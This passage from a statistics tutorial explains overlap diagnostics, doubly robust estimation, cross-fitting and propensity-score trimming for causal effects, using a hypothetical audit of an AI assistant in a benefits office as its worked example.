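For the claims decided with AI, the weights are 1.11 on 3,600 simple claims, 2 on 2,000 middling ones and 50 on 40 complex ones. They sum to 10,000, and their squares sum to 4,444 + 8,000 + 100,000 = 112,444. For estimating the error rate with AI, these 5,640 claims therefore have an effective sample size of 10,000²/112,444, or about 889. Without the complex claims, the weights sum to 8,000 and their squares to 12,444, so the remaining 5,600 claims have an effective sample size of about 5,143. The 4,360 claims decided without AI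 have an effective sample size of about 1,998, and the reduction comes from the 400 simple claims.

Recomputing the effective sample size with one source of weight removed shows how much that source reduces it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applies this idea to two sets of weights, one correcting for who started a treatment and the other for the analysts' removal of people from the follow-up. In the full cohort, the second set caused most of the reduction. Even after the analysts restricted the cohort to people with better overlap, the effective sample size was only about 25–35% of the original number.

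The formula assumes that all outcomes vary equally, but in the office they don't. With AI, 40% of complex claims go wrong, compared with 6% of simple ones, so the outcomes of complex claims vary more, and those claims carry the heaviest weights. The estimated error rate with AI is therefore only about as precise as one from 550 randomly chosen claims. The auditor can't know this before she looks at outcomes, so she should treat 889 as a rough guide.

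### How well the model separates the groups

The last routine diagnostic is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case from the AI group has a higher propensity score than a randomly chosen case from the other group, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the recorded characteristics do not help predict AI use, and an AUC of 1 means they separate the groups completely. The office's AUC is 0.85. Propensity models in some studies of coding agents (AI programs that write and edit software) have AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, as a later section describes.

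A high AUC is usually desirable in a predictive model, but in the model that predicts which cases went through the AI, it warns that few cases have a close counterpart in the other group. A low AUC doesn't prove that the comparison is safe, because the records may omit whatever staff based their choice on. The auditor should compute the AUC on cases that she did not use to fit the model, because a flexible model can memorise which cases went through the AI, and this inflates the AUC.

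The AUC and the overlapping coefficient average over all cases, so a small group at the edge barely affects them. Suppose caseworkers had decided none of the 2,000 complex claims with AI, instead of 40. A fifth of the caseload would have no AI-decided claims to compare with, yet most of the diagnostics for the AI group would barely change or would improve.

| Diagnostic | 40 complex claims decided with AI | None |
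|---|---|---|
| Overlapping coefficient | 45% | 45% |
| Largest weight | 50 | 2 |
| Weight held by the heaviest 1% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Effective sample size | 889 | 5,143 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Sum of the weights | 10,000 | 8,000 |

We can detect poor overlap by summing the weights in each group. If overlap holds and the scores are accurate, each sum should be roughly the total number of cases, because each group is weighted to represent the whole population. If the weights for the assisted claims add up to 8,000 in a caseload of 10,000, those claims represent only four-fifths of it.

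### How fast the scores thin out near zero

The effective sample size describes the records that the auditor has, but she may also want to know how much more records would help. That depends on how many cases have scores close to 0 or 1. Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, summarise this with a *tail parameter* $\gamma_0$, which is greater than 1. For small $x$, the share of cases with a score below $x$ is roughly

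$$P\big(e(X)\le x\big)\approx c\,x^{\gamma_0-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A smaller $\gamma_0$ means more cases near zero. With $c=1$ and 10,000 cases, about 1 case has a score below 0.01 if $\gamma_0=3$, about 100 if $\gamma_0=2$ and about 1,000 if $\gamma_0=1.5$. In the last situation, only three or so of those 1,000 cases would go through the AI, and each would have a weight above 100.

At $\gamma_0=2$ the scores near zero are spread evenly, so the histogram gives a rough idea of whether $\gamma_0$ is above or below 2. It is above 2 if the bars get shorter as the score approaches zero, and below 2 if they get taller. The auditor repeats the check for scores near one using $1-e(X)$, which determines the weights of the cases handled without AI.

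A case with score $e$ goes through the AI with probability $e$ and then has a weight of $1/e$, so its expected squared weight is $e\times 1/e^2=1/e$. The weights therefore have a finite variance only if the average of $1/e$ over all cases is finite, which requires $\gamma_0$ to be above 2. If $c=1$ and the formula holds over the whole range, this average is $(\gamma_0-1)/(\gamma_0-2)$, which is 2 at $\gamma_0=3$, 11 at $\gamma_0=2.1$ and infinite at 2.

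Dorn (2026), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, uses the parameter to separate three cases.

| Case | Scores near zero | Variance of the weights | Precision as the sample grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict overlap | None below some fixed level | Finite | Usual rate |
| Somewhat weak overlap ($\gamma_0>2$) | Some, thinning out towards zero | Finite | Usual rate is still possible |
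| Very weak overlap ($\gamma_0<2$) | Many, possibly piling up at zero | Infinite | Slower than the usual rate |

At the usual rate, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many cases. With very weak overlap, the error of ordinary IPW shrinks more slowly. Ma and Wang's results imply an error of order $n^{-(1-1/\gamma_0)}$, so at $\gamma_0=1.5$ halving it takes eight times as many cases. The errors also no longer follow a bell curve and may be lopsided, which makes the standard interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate unreliable.

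A cleverer estimator would not restore the usual rate. The econometricians Khan and Tamer showed in 2010 that below 2 no estimator can reach it in every population that fits the assumptions. The reason lies in the *efficiency bound*, the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples when the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the outcome model. That variance is $V/n$, with

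$$V=E\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y(1)\mid X)}{e(X)}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y(0)\mid X)}{1-e(X)}+\big(\tau(X)-\tau\big)^2\right].$$

If outcomes for cases with scores near zero are at all unpredictable, the first term is infinite whenever the average of $1/e(X)$ is infinite. Two populations can look alike in nearly all the records but differ in how the cases with tiny scores would fare with the AI. The auditor can tell which population she has only from the few of those cases that were assisted, and below 2 they arrive too slowly. An estimator may still do well in some populations, but the auditor cannot know whether hers is one of them.

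No claim in the benefits office has a score below 0.02 or above 0.90, so the office has strict overlap by Dorn's definition. Its $V$ is about 3.07, of which 2.4 comes from the complex claims decided with AI. With 10,000 claims, the smallest achievable standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the true effect of 1.2 points. Dorn's cases describe what happens as the sample grows, so the effective sample size is a better guide to whether an auditor's sample is large enough.

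### A formal test

Judging the slope of a histogram near zero by eye is not very rigorous. *Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024) proposes a statistical test instead. The null hypothesis is that the average of $1/e(X)$ is infinite, which corresponds to $\gamma_0\le 2$, and the alternative is that it is finite. Rejecting the null therefore suggests that standard estimators will behave normally.

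The test uses only the $k$ smallest estimated scores, $e_{(1)}\le\dots\le e_{(k)}$. It turns them into weights and expresses the gaps between the weights as ratios:

$$T_j=\frac{1/e_{(j)}-1/e_{(k)}}{1/e_{(1)}-1/e_{(k)}}.$$

In large samples, the distribution of these ratios depends only on how heavy the tail is. When the tail is heavy, the largest weight tends to be much larger than the others, and most of the ratios are close to zero. The test compares how likely the observed ratios are under tails light enough for the average to be finite with how likely they are under heavier tails. The auditor fits the propensity model she will use for the estimate, picks a starting $k$ with a data-driven rule from the paper, and runs the test for a range of values around it. She then does the same for scores near 1.

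Ma and colleagues tried the test on two datasets. One compares 185 people in a US job-training programme with 2,490 people from a household survey. For scores near zero, the p-values ran from 0.52 to 1.00, so the test gave no evidence of adequate overlap there. The other dataset covers 5,735 hospital patients, some of whom had a heart catheter inserted. With 75 or more scores, the test rejected the null near both zero and one. With 25 scores, it did not reject near zero under any of the three propensity models.

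A failure to reject may only mean that the test lacked power. In simulations with a tail parameter of about 2.5, where the test should reject, it did so about 15% of the time with 25 scores and about half the time with 100. Using more scores brings in some from outside the tail, which can make the test reject too often. At the boundary value of 2, with 2,000 cases and 100 scores, it wrongly rejected about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

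The test also requires the smallest scores to be accurate in relative terms, so mistaking 0.001 for 0.002 counts as a large error. Ma and colleagues prove that logistic regression meets this condition in large samples under mild assumptions, but warn that the condition is much harder to justify for methods that average over nearby cases. The test cannot be used in the benefits office, because the 2,000 lowest scores are all 0.02 and every ratio is zero divided by zero. It suits records with enough fields to spread the scores out.

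### More fields, less overlap

The usual defence of unconfoundedness is that the auditor has adjusted for nearly everything that could matter, and those extra fields strengthen it. But each one may also help to predict who used the AI, which would reduce overlap. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, describes this as a tension between unconfoundedness and overlap, the two assumptions on which observational studies rely.

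Many small differences can add up to a propensity score near 0 or 1. Suppose the odds of AI use start at even, and each of 20 independent yes-or-no fields multiplies them by 1.5 for a yes and divides them by 1.5 for a no. One field alone moves the score from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4. A claim with 15 yeses and 5 noes, however, has odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and a score of 0.98.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, worked out how much strict overlap rules out when there are many fields. Suppose that half of the cases go through the AI, that all scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and that the fields are independent with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Their bound on the average gap between the two groups' means, over $p$ fields, is then

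$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left|\mu_1^{(k)}-\mu_0^{(k)}\right|\;\le\;\frac{2.67}{\sqrt p}.$$

The average gap between the groups can be as large as 0.84 standard deviations with 10 fields, but no more than 0.08 with 1,000. With 1,000 fields, the groups must therefore be nearly identical on most of them, which is hard to believe when staff chose the cases. The bound is much looser when fields are strongly correlated, as a claimant's age and pension status are.

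Overlap also limits prediction accuracy. If every score lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, no model can predict AI use correctly more than $1-\eta$ of the time. So if a model predicts it correctly for 98% of cases, at most 20% of cases can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. An auditor who kept only those cases would discard at least 80% of the data.

These results concern strict overlap, a stronger condition than an estimator requires. D'Amour and colleagues note that if a field follows a bell curve in both groups, strict overlap fails unless the two curves are identical. But when the curves differ only in their averages, scores become rare very quickly as they approach zero, which is a far milder problem than Dorn's very weak case. Overlap is still difficult in practice because each informative field pushes more scores towards 0 and 1.

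The fields that make unconfoundedness believable are often the ones that destroy overlap. In the earlier example, half the middling claims have tidy paperwork, half have messy paperwork, and the assistant has no effect. This time, caseworkers use it on 98% of the tidy claims and 2% of the messy ones. If the records omit the state of the paperwork, every middling claim has a score of 0.5, and the 2,000 claims decided with AI have an effective sample size of 2,000. The overlap looks perfect, but the useless assistant appears to cut errors by 19 points. If the records include the state of the paperwork, the bias disappears, but the 40 messy claims decided with AI each have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 157.

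The auditor should leave out fields that predict AI use but have no other connection to the outcome, such as which desks received the software first. Adjusting for them removes no bias and makes overlap worse. Identifying these fields takes knowledge of the office, because a field that looks irrelevant may be a proxy for something that affects the outcome. If the most experienced caseworkers received the software first, for example, leaving out the rollout order would introduce bias.

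The other remedies that D'Amour and colleagues discuss replace overlap with assumptions. The auditor can assume that only a few fields influence AI use, but then unconfoundedness has to hold given those fields alone. She can assume that only a few fields determine the outcomes, and then she needs overlap only in those fields. Or she can assume that the AI has the same effect on every case and extrapolate from the cases that overlap. In the benefits office, that assumption tripled the estimated reduction in errors.

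## The doubly robust estimate, and what dropping extreme cases does to it

Suppose the auditor extrapolates anyway. She sees that the assistant lowers the error rate by 4 points on both simple and middling claims, and assumes that it does the same on complex ones. Her regression therefore predicts that 26% of complex claims go wrong with AI, when the true figure is 40%. Its other predictions are correct, but this error raises the estimated reduction over all 10,000 claims from 1.2 points to 4.0.

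The records contain evidence against the 26%. Caseworkers decided 40 complex claims with the assistant, and 16 of those decisions were wrong, while the regression predicts about 10. A *doubly robust* (DR) estimator starts from the regression and corrects it using such differences between observed and predicted outcomes.

### The formula, term by term

The estimator goes back to work by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994 and also goes by the name of augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). In the notation used so far, it is

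$$\hat\tau_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigg\{\underbrace{\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)}_{\text{regression}}+\underbrace{\frac{Z_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_1(X_i)\big)}{\hat e(X_i)}}_{\text{correction, cases with AI}}-\underbrace{\frac{(1-Z_i)\,\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i)\big)}{1-\hat e(X_i)}}_{\text{correction, cases without AI}}\Bigg\}.$$

The regression part is the outcome regression from earlier, applied to every case. The correction for cases with AI multiplies each case's *residual*, its actual outcome minus the predicted one, by one over the propensity score. The correction for the other group does the same with one over $1-\hat e(X_i)$. The estimator therefore applies IPW to the residuals instead of the outcomes.

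In the benefits office, the regression's residuals average out except on the 40 complex claims decided with AI. Those claims had 16 errors and the regression predicted 10.4, a difference of 5.6. Each of these claims has a weight of 50, so the correction is 280 errors, the number the regression missed across all 2,000 complex claims. Dividing by 10,000 claims gives a correction of 2.8 percentage points.

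| Kind of claim | Regression | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Middling | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Complex | −0.8 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| All claims (points) | −4.0 | +2.8 | −1.2 |

The DR estimate is a 1.2-point reduction, which is the true ATE.

When overlap is good, the correction changes the estimate little. Karim applied six variants of the DR estimator to the data about smokers, and their estimates of the weight gain from quitting ranged from 3.32 to 3.39 kg, close to the regression and IPW estimates given earlier.

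### Why the bias is a product of two errors

The name "doubly robust" refers to a piece of algebra. Let $m_1(X)$, $m_0(X)$ and $p(X)$ be the functions that the fitted outcome and propensity models approach as the sample grows, and let $\mu_1(X)$, $\mu_0(X)$ and $e(X)$ be the true ones. Among cases with characteristics $X$, a share $e$ goes through the AI, and under unconfoundedness their average residual is $\mu_1-m_1$. The estimator's average value for the outcome with AI is therefore $m_1+\frac{e}{p}(\mu_1-m_1)$, and its error is

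$$m_1+\frac{e}{p}(\mu_1-m_1)-\mu_1=\frac{(p-e)(m_1-\mu_1)}{p}.$$

The same steps for the outcome without AI give a matching term, and the bias of the whole estimate is

$$E\left[(p-e)\left\{\frac{m_1-\mu_1}{p}+\frac{m_0-\mu_0}{1-p}\right\}\right].$$

Every term is the product of an error in the propensity model and an error in the outcome model. A term is zero if either the propensity scores are right, which makes $p-e$ zero, or the regression is right, which makes the bracket zero. The auditor therefore gets a biased answer only if both models are wrong for the same cases.

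Because the regression is wrong about complex claims in the office, the estimate depends on their propensity scores. If the propensity model scored them at 0.04 instead of 0.02, the weight would fall to 25, the correction would halve, and the estimated reduction would be 2.6 points. If it scored them at 0.01, the weight would be 100 and the finding would reverse, with the assistant appearing to make decisions worse by 1.6 points. The same one-percentage-point error on middling claims, from 0.50 to 0.49, would move the estimate by only about 0.1 points, even with the same 14-point mistake in the regression, because the weight is $1/p$ and changes much less when $p$ is near 0.5.

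The product is also why analysts combine this formula with machine learning. The errors of flexible models shrink slowly as data grows, and they pass in full into a regression estimate. In the DR estimate, the two models' errors are multiplied together. If each model is typically off by less than 0.1, the product is below 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error with 10,000 cases. But this guarantee weakens as overlap does, because the product can be multiplied by up to one over the smallest score, or 50 in the office.

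### What the formula leaves to chance

The algebra describes an average over many samples, and the auditor has only one. Yang and colleagues rewrote the estimator's error for a single sample and found that each case's mistake in the predicted outcome with AI carries the multiplier

$$\frac{Z_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)}.$$

For a complex claim decided with AI this is 0.98/0.02 = 49, and for one decided without AI it is −1. There are 40 complex claims decided with AI and 1,960 decided without it, and 40 × 49 = 1,960, so the regression's 14-point mistake cancels exactly. It cancels only because the 40 claims went wrong at the same rate as the other 1,960 would have with AI. If chance makes slightly more of the 40 go wrong, the formula multiplies the excess by 49, even when the propensity model is correct.

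Each wrong decision among those 40 claims adds 0.37 points to the estimate, and each right one subtracts 0.13. With 19 wrong decisions instead of 16, the correction grows from 2.8 to 4.3 points and the estimate changes sign, as the IPW estimate did. The DR estimator removes the regression's bias by relying on the same 40 claims.

The standard error of the doubly robust (DR) estimate is the standard deviation, across cases, of the quantity in braces in the DR formula, divided by $\sqrt N$. For the office it is 1.8 points, the smallest achievable according to the efficiency bound. The 95% interval runs from a 4.7-point reduction in errors to a 2.3-point increase.

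### Cross-fitting

The correction works only if the residuals reflect the model's error on claims it was not fitted to. If the auditor replaces her simple regression with a flexible model that memorises all 40 complex claims decided with AI, it will predict an error for each of the 16 that went wrong and none for the other 24. Every residual is then zero, so the correction is zero and the DR estimate depends entirely on what the model predicts for the other 1,960.

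*Cross-fitting* prevents this by never scoring a case with models that were fitted to it.

1. Split the cases at random into, say, five equal parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit the propensity and outcome models on the other four.
3. Use those models to compute the quantity in braces for each case in the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then average over all cases.

Econometricians call the result *double* or *debiased machine learning*. Karim shows that, for the ATE, it is the same formula as above with the models fitted this way. For hospital patients with heart catheters, the outcome model's typical residual was 0.30 when Karim scored patients with models fitted to those same patients and 0.42 with cross-fitting. Cross-fitting also doubled the average correction and raised the estimated increase in deaths within 30 days from 3.3 to 4.3 percentage points. The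 true effect is unknown, so the comparison shows how much the choice can matter but not which estimate is closer to the truth.

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation with 10,000 repetitions. Coverage, the share of repeated samples in which a 95% confidence interval contains the true value, was 94.5% for the DR estimator with cross-fitting and 91.1% without it. Cross-fitting also cut the bias by two-thirds. It did little for the simpler methods, and even with it, coverage was 83.4% for regression alone and 85.1% for IPW alone. The auditor therefore needs both the doubly robust correction and cross-fitting. In a smaller benchmark that Karim ran, with 747 cases and 50 sets of simulated outcomes, cross-fitting made the intervals too cautious. They were about 30% wider and contained the true value 99% of the time, against 90% without cross-fitting.

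The random split also adds noise. Over 100 splits of the catheter data, the cross-fitted estimate ranged from 3.8 to 4.7 points. An analyst could keep drawing new splits until she liked the answer, so Karim recommends fixing the number of repetitions in advance and reporting the median estimate.

None of this adds comparable claims. With the data split into five parts, each outcome model would be fitted to roughly 32 of the 40 complex claims with AI and checked against the other 8.

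### Two ways to trim

An auditor who finds that her answer depends on 40 claims will be tempted to remove them. She can do so in two ways, both often called trimming.

*Case trimming* drops every case with an extreme score, whichever way staff handled it. With a cut-off of 0.05, it leaves the 8,000 simple and middling claims. The DR estimate for these claims is a 4.0-point reduction, which is the true average effect.

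*Residual trimming* keeps all 10,000 claims in the regression part and drops only the weighted residuals of cases with extreme weights, here the 40 complex claims decided with AI. This removes the correction and leaves only the regression's prediction for everyone, also a 4.0-point reduction, which is wrong for the 10,000 claims as a whole.

Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, split the ATE into a part from cases with adequate overlap and a part from the rest, and the split makes the difference plain. In the office it is

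$$\underbrace{0.8\times(-4)}_{\text{simple and middling}}+\underbrace{0.2\times(+10)}_{\text{complex}}=-3.2+2.0=-1.2.$$

Case trimming discards the 2.0 and rescales the −3.2 to −4.0. Residual trimming replaces the 2.0 with the regression's prediction, 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8.

| Estimator | Claims it describes | Estimate | 95% interval | True effect on those claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR, untrimmed | 10,000 | −1.2 | −4.7 to +2.3 | −1.2 |
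| DR, case trimming | 8,000 | −4.0 | −5.9 to −2.1 | −4.0 |
| DR, residual trimming | 10,000 | −4.0 | −5.6 to −2.4 | −1.2 |

(The interval in the last row takes the regression's predictions as fixed.)

The two trimmed estimates are the same number, which is correct for part of the caseload but wrong for the whole. An auditor who reports only that she "trimmed at 0.05" doesn't tell readers which of the two she is describing. The number of cases dropped can also mislead. Residual trimming affects only 40 claims, or 0.4% of the caseload, but the estimate then relies on the regression alone for how 2,000 claims fare with AI.

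Real data can show the same gap. In *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study of young children's test scores in which a threshold of 0.05 applied to the weights of 36 to 38 children, about 0.7% of the sample. But 35–38% of the sample had the same recorded profile as one of those children, so dropping every child with a matching profile would remove more than a third of the data.

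Case trimming is the less misleading of the two, provided that the auditor describes the remaining population in words a manager would recognise. A useful report would say, "The assistant cut errors by 4 points on simple and middling claims, and we cannot say what it did on complex ones." If it instead gave the result "among claims with adequate overlap", the manager might overlook the claims that were excluded.

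### The 0.1 rule

Many analysts drop cases with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. Crump, Hotz and colleagues proposed this rule in *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), a working paper they published in 2009 as *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*. They looked for the group of cases whose average effect can be estimated most precisely. Dropping extreme cases removes those whose effects are hardest to estimate precisely, but it also leaves fewer cases.

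If outcomes are equally variable for all cases, the difficulty of a case depends only on its score:

$$k(X)=\frac{1}{e(X)\,(1-e(X))}.$$

$k$ is 4 for a middling claim, 11.1 for a simple one and 51.0 for a complex one. The variance of the best estimate for a group $A$ is proportional to the average $k$ in the group divided by the share of cases in it, $E[k(X)\mid X\in A]/P(X\in A)$. Crump and colleagues proved that the group with the lowest variance leaves out exactly those cases whose $k$ is more than twice the average among the cases kept. The factor is two because the variance is proportional to the sum of $k$ over the kept cases divided by the square of their number, so dropping 1% of the cases shrinks the divisor by about 2%.

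The average $k$ for the whole office is 16.2. Complex claims average 51.0, more than twice that, so they are dropped. The remaining 8,000 claims average 7.6, and simple claims, at 11.1, are below twice that, so they are kept. Dividing the new average by the share of claims kept gives a variance measure of 7.6/0.8 = 9.4, down from 16.2. The cut-off $\alpha$ solves $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))=15.1$, where 15.1 is twice the unrounded average for the remaining claims, which gives $\alpha = 0.07$.

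The 0.1 cut-off comes from trying this formula on many possible distributions of scores. For bell-shaped, flat and U-shaped distributions from the Beta family, a fixed cut-off of 0.1 never gave a variance more than 4% above the smallest achievable, while a cut-off of 0.01 was sometimes much worse. The 0.1 cut-off is a good approximation for smooth distributions, but the office's simple claims all have a score of 0.90, exactly on the boundary. If caseworkers had used the assistant on 3,601 of them instead of 3,600, the rule would also discard all 4,000 simple claims.

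An auditor can easily compute the cut-offs for her own data. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) did so with observational data that could be checked against an experiment, and kept propensity scores from 0.026 to 0.974, a far wider range than 0.1 to 0.9. Trimming to this range still removed 32% of the sample (8% of the treated cases and 33% of the controls). The paper applied the same cut-offs to the experimental sample before comparing the observational and experimental estimates, so that both described the same kind of case.

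The rule suits an audit because, like the overlap diagnostics, it uses no outcomes. Crump and colleagues also advise reporting the estimate for the trimmed group alongside the estimate for everyone.

They acknowledge that the group is not of interest in itself and was chosen because it is easy to measure. But they suggest that the approach suits questions about whether a treatment harms or helps at least some group. For example, it can detect a drug's side effect if the effect occurs among the kinds of patients who sometimes get the drug and sometimes don't. It fails in the benefits office because the rule discards the claims on which the assistant does harm. This problem is likely to be common in audits of AI, since staff tend to avoid a tool where they expect it to do badly.

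Where overlap is very poor, the estimate can depend more on the trimming cut-off than on anything else. Karim applied several cut-offs to the job-training data from earlier. Without trimming, the cross-fitted DR estimate was that training lowered annual earnings by $1,284, with an interval entirely below zero. Trimming to scores between 0.05 and 0.95 kept 16% of the people and gave a gain of $484. Trimming to scores between 0.10 and 0.90 kept 11% and gave a loss of $27. Both trimmed intervals included zero, and neither accounted for the fact that the scores used for trimming were themselves estimated. The three estimates are for different populations, so they need not agree.

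### A simulation in which trimming cost nothing

The best recent evidence for trimming comes from the simulation by Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier, which used 500 cases and a true effect of 1. In its hardest setting, only about 10% of cases received the treatment, and 68% had propensity scores outside 0.05 to 0.95. The table shows each method's typical (root mean squared) error over 10,000 simulated datasets. In the right-hand column, the outcome model wrongly uses the square of one characteristic instead of the characteristic itself.

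| Method | Both models right | Outcome model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DR, untrimmed | 2.31 | 4.06 |
| DR, trimmed at 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Regression alone | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Overlap weighting | 0.20 | 0.20 |

(Overlap weighting, which a later section explains, gives most weight to cases with scores near 0.5 and uses no outcome model.)

The untrimmed estimator's typical error is more than twice the effect, even with both models right. Its bias was only −0.01, so almost all of that error comes from variance. Regression alone does much better. Yang and colleagues therefore point out that, with poor overlap, the DR estimator performs tolerably only when the outcome model is right, and that an auditor who knew her outcome model was right would not need the correction. With good overlap and 40% treated, double robustness does protect against a wrong outcome model, which raised the typical error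 only from 0.11 to 0.14.

The instability was concentrated in cases with extreme propensity scores. With 40% treated, poor overlap and a wrong outcome model, the average error was about 5.1 among the tenth of cases with the most extreme scores, against 0.16 among the middle half. Trimming removes those extreme cases and the regression's predictions for them, so it reduces the error from both causes. It helped much less when both models were wrong, because it doesn't correct the models for the cases that remain.

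Yang and colleagues gave every simulated case the same effect, 1. The average effect among the roughly one third of cases left after trimming is therefore also exactly 1, and an estimate for those cases is equally good for everyone. The simulation measures how much stability trimming adds, but it can't show the error that trimming can introduce by changing the population.

In the benefits office, the effect is −4.0 points for the claims kept and −1.2 for all claims, a gap of 2.8 points. Case trimming estimates the effect on all 10,000 claims with a typical error of about 3.0 points, compared with 1.8 without trimming. Its typical error for the 8,000 claims kept is about 1.0. More data reduces the random error but not the 2.8-point gap, so the size of the caseload affects which method is more accurate for the whole office. With fewer than about 3,000 claims, trimming would have the smaller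 error. With 100,000, the error would be 0.6 without trimming and still 2.8 with it.

An auditor cannot directly check whether the effect is the same for every case, but an estimate that shifts with the trimming cut-off is a warning that it may not be. Yang and colleagues compared two operations for uterine fibroids in 1,060 patients. The estimated difference in quality of life was 4.93 points untrimmed, 4.95 with a cut-off of 0.05 and 3.73 with a cut-off of 0.1, while the standard error barely changed, from 1.79 to 1.69. They took this as a sign that the effect may differ considerably between groups of patients. Staff use AI tools selectively because they expect them to work better on some cases, so equal effects would be surprising there.

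### Residual trimming and the wrong regression

Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues tested how residual trimming affects double robustness. They ran 10,000 simulations of 10,000 units each, with a true effect of zero. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares changes over time in the two groups (a later section applies it to staggered AI rollouts). They estimated the effect on the treated group only, so the extreme weights belong to untreated units with propensity scores near 1. Between 5% and 10% of the untreated units have scores above 0.95.

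When only the propensity model was wrong, trimming was harmless, and the 95% intervals contained zero close to 95% of the time at every threshold. When only the outcome model was wrong, coverage fell to 71% at a threshold of 0.05 and to 34% at 0.10, although an untrimmed doubly robust estimator is supposed to work in that case.

The algebra from earlier explains the collapse. For the ATE, suppose that the propensity model is right and the auditor drops the weighted residuals of AI cases with scores below a threshold $h$. Among cases with characteristics $X$, those residuals would have contributed $\frac{e}{e}(\mu_1-m_1)$ on average, so the estimate for the outcome with AI now falls short by

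$$E\big[(\mu_1(X)-m_1(X))\;\mathbf 1\{e(X)<h\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{e(X)<h\}$ is 1 for cases below the threshold and 0 for the rest. This is the share of cases below the threshold times the regression's average mistake on them. In the office it is 20% of 14 points, or 2.8. If the regression is right, the mistake is zero and trimming loses nothing. If it is wrong, the weighted residuals were the only thing correcting it, and the auditor has deleted them where she is least able to check the regression by other means. The trimmed estimator is right only if the outcome model is right, so it has one chance where the untrimmed estimator had two. The bias correction in the next section estimates this missing quantity and adds it back.

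A higher threshold makes the problem worse because it leaves more cases to the regression, even though stricter trimming is usually seen as more careful. More data also makes it worse if the threshold stays fixed, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. In the office, with the regression's predictions taken as given, an interval from residual trimming would contain the true ATE about 60% of the time with 2,500 claims, about 7% of the time with 10,000, and practically never with 40,000.

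This does not show up in the standard errors. For the office, the standard error is 0.8 points with residual trimming, 1.0 with case trimming and 1.8 with no trimming. Ma, Huang and Namkoong simulated the common practice of trying thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 and keeping the one with the shortest interval. Even with the true propensity scores, the estimates moved away from the true effect as overlap worsened, and the intervals often missed it. The untrimmed intervals were very wide but stayed centred around the true effect.

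## Trimming with a bias correction

Residual trimming left the benefits office's estimate off by 2.8 percentage points. *Bias-corrected trimming* (DR-BC) estimates what the trimmed residuals would have contributed and adds it back, so the estimate is still meant to describe all 10,000 claims. Ma, Sant'Anna, Sasaki and Ura posted the method in 2023 and rewrote the paper in April 2026. The idea comes from *Estimation and Inference for Moments of Ratios* (Sasaki and Ura, 2017), which corrects trimmed IPW in the same way.

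### An average of ratios

Sasaki and Ura consider the average of a ratio $B/A$ when $A$ can be close to zero. In IPW, $A$ is the propensity score, and $B$ is the outcome for cases handled with the AI and zero for the rest. The DR estimator's correction for cases with AI is also an average of this kind, with

$$A=\hat e(X),\qquad B=Z\,\big(Y-\hat\mu_1(X)\big).$$

For cases without AI, $A$ is $1-\hat e(X)$ and $B$ is $(1-Z)(Y-\hat\mu_0(X))$.

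The method depends on a curve, the mean of $B$ among all cases with the same value of $A$:

$$\xi(a)=E[\,B\mid A=a\,].$$

To find $\xi(0.30)$, for example, the auditor averages over all cases with a score of 0.30, using the residual for cases handled with AI and zero for the others.

The curve passes through zero at $a=0$ if either model is right. If the propensity model is right, a share $a$ of the cases with score $a$ goes through the AI, so $\xi(a)=a\,d(a)$, where $d(a)$ is the regression's average error on cases with that score. The curve approaches zero as $a$ does because hardly any AI cases are left to contribute a residual. If the regression is right, the residuals average zero at every score, so the curve is zero everywhere, even if the propensity model is wrong. If both models are wrong, the curve need not pass through zero and the correction has no justification.

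Near the left-hand end, $\xi(a)/a$ is zero divided by zero, but it settles down to the slope of the curve at that point, $\xi'(0)$. With a correct propensity model, this slope is $d(0)$, the regression's average mistake on cases with scores close to zero. Trimming at a threshold $h$ removes the average of $\xi(A)/A$ over cases with $A<h$, and this is roughly the share of such cases multiplied by the slope:

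$$E\!\left[\frac{B}{A}\,\mathbf 1\{A<h\}\right]\approx P(A<h)\;\xi'(0).$$

The auditor can estimate the slope without dividing anything by a tiny score.

### The full estimator

With $E_n$ as the average over the $n$ cases in the records, Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues replace each average of $B/A$ with

$$\hat\alpha(h)=\underbrace{E_n\!\left[\frac{B}{A}\,\mathbf 1\{A\ge h\}\right]}_{\text{trimmed mean}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\kappa=1}^{k}\frac{E_n\!\left[A^{\kappa-1}\,\mathbf 1\{A<h\}\right]}{\kappa!}\;\hat\xi^{(\kappa)}(0)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

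Here $\hat\xi^{(\kappa)}(0)$ is the estimated $\kappa$-th derivative of the curve at zero, and $k$ is the order of the correction. With $k=1$, the sum is the share of cases below the threshold times the estimated slope. Higher orders allow for the curve bending inside the trimmed region.

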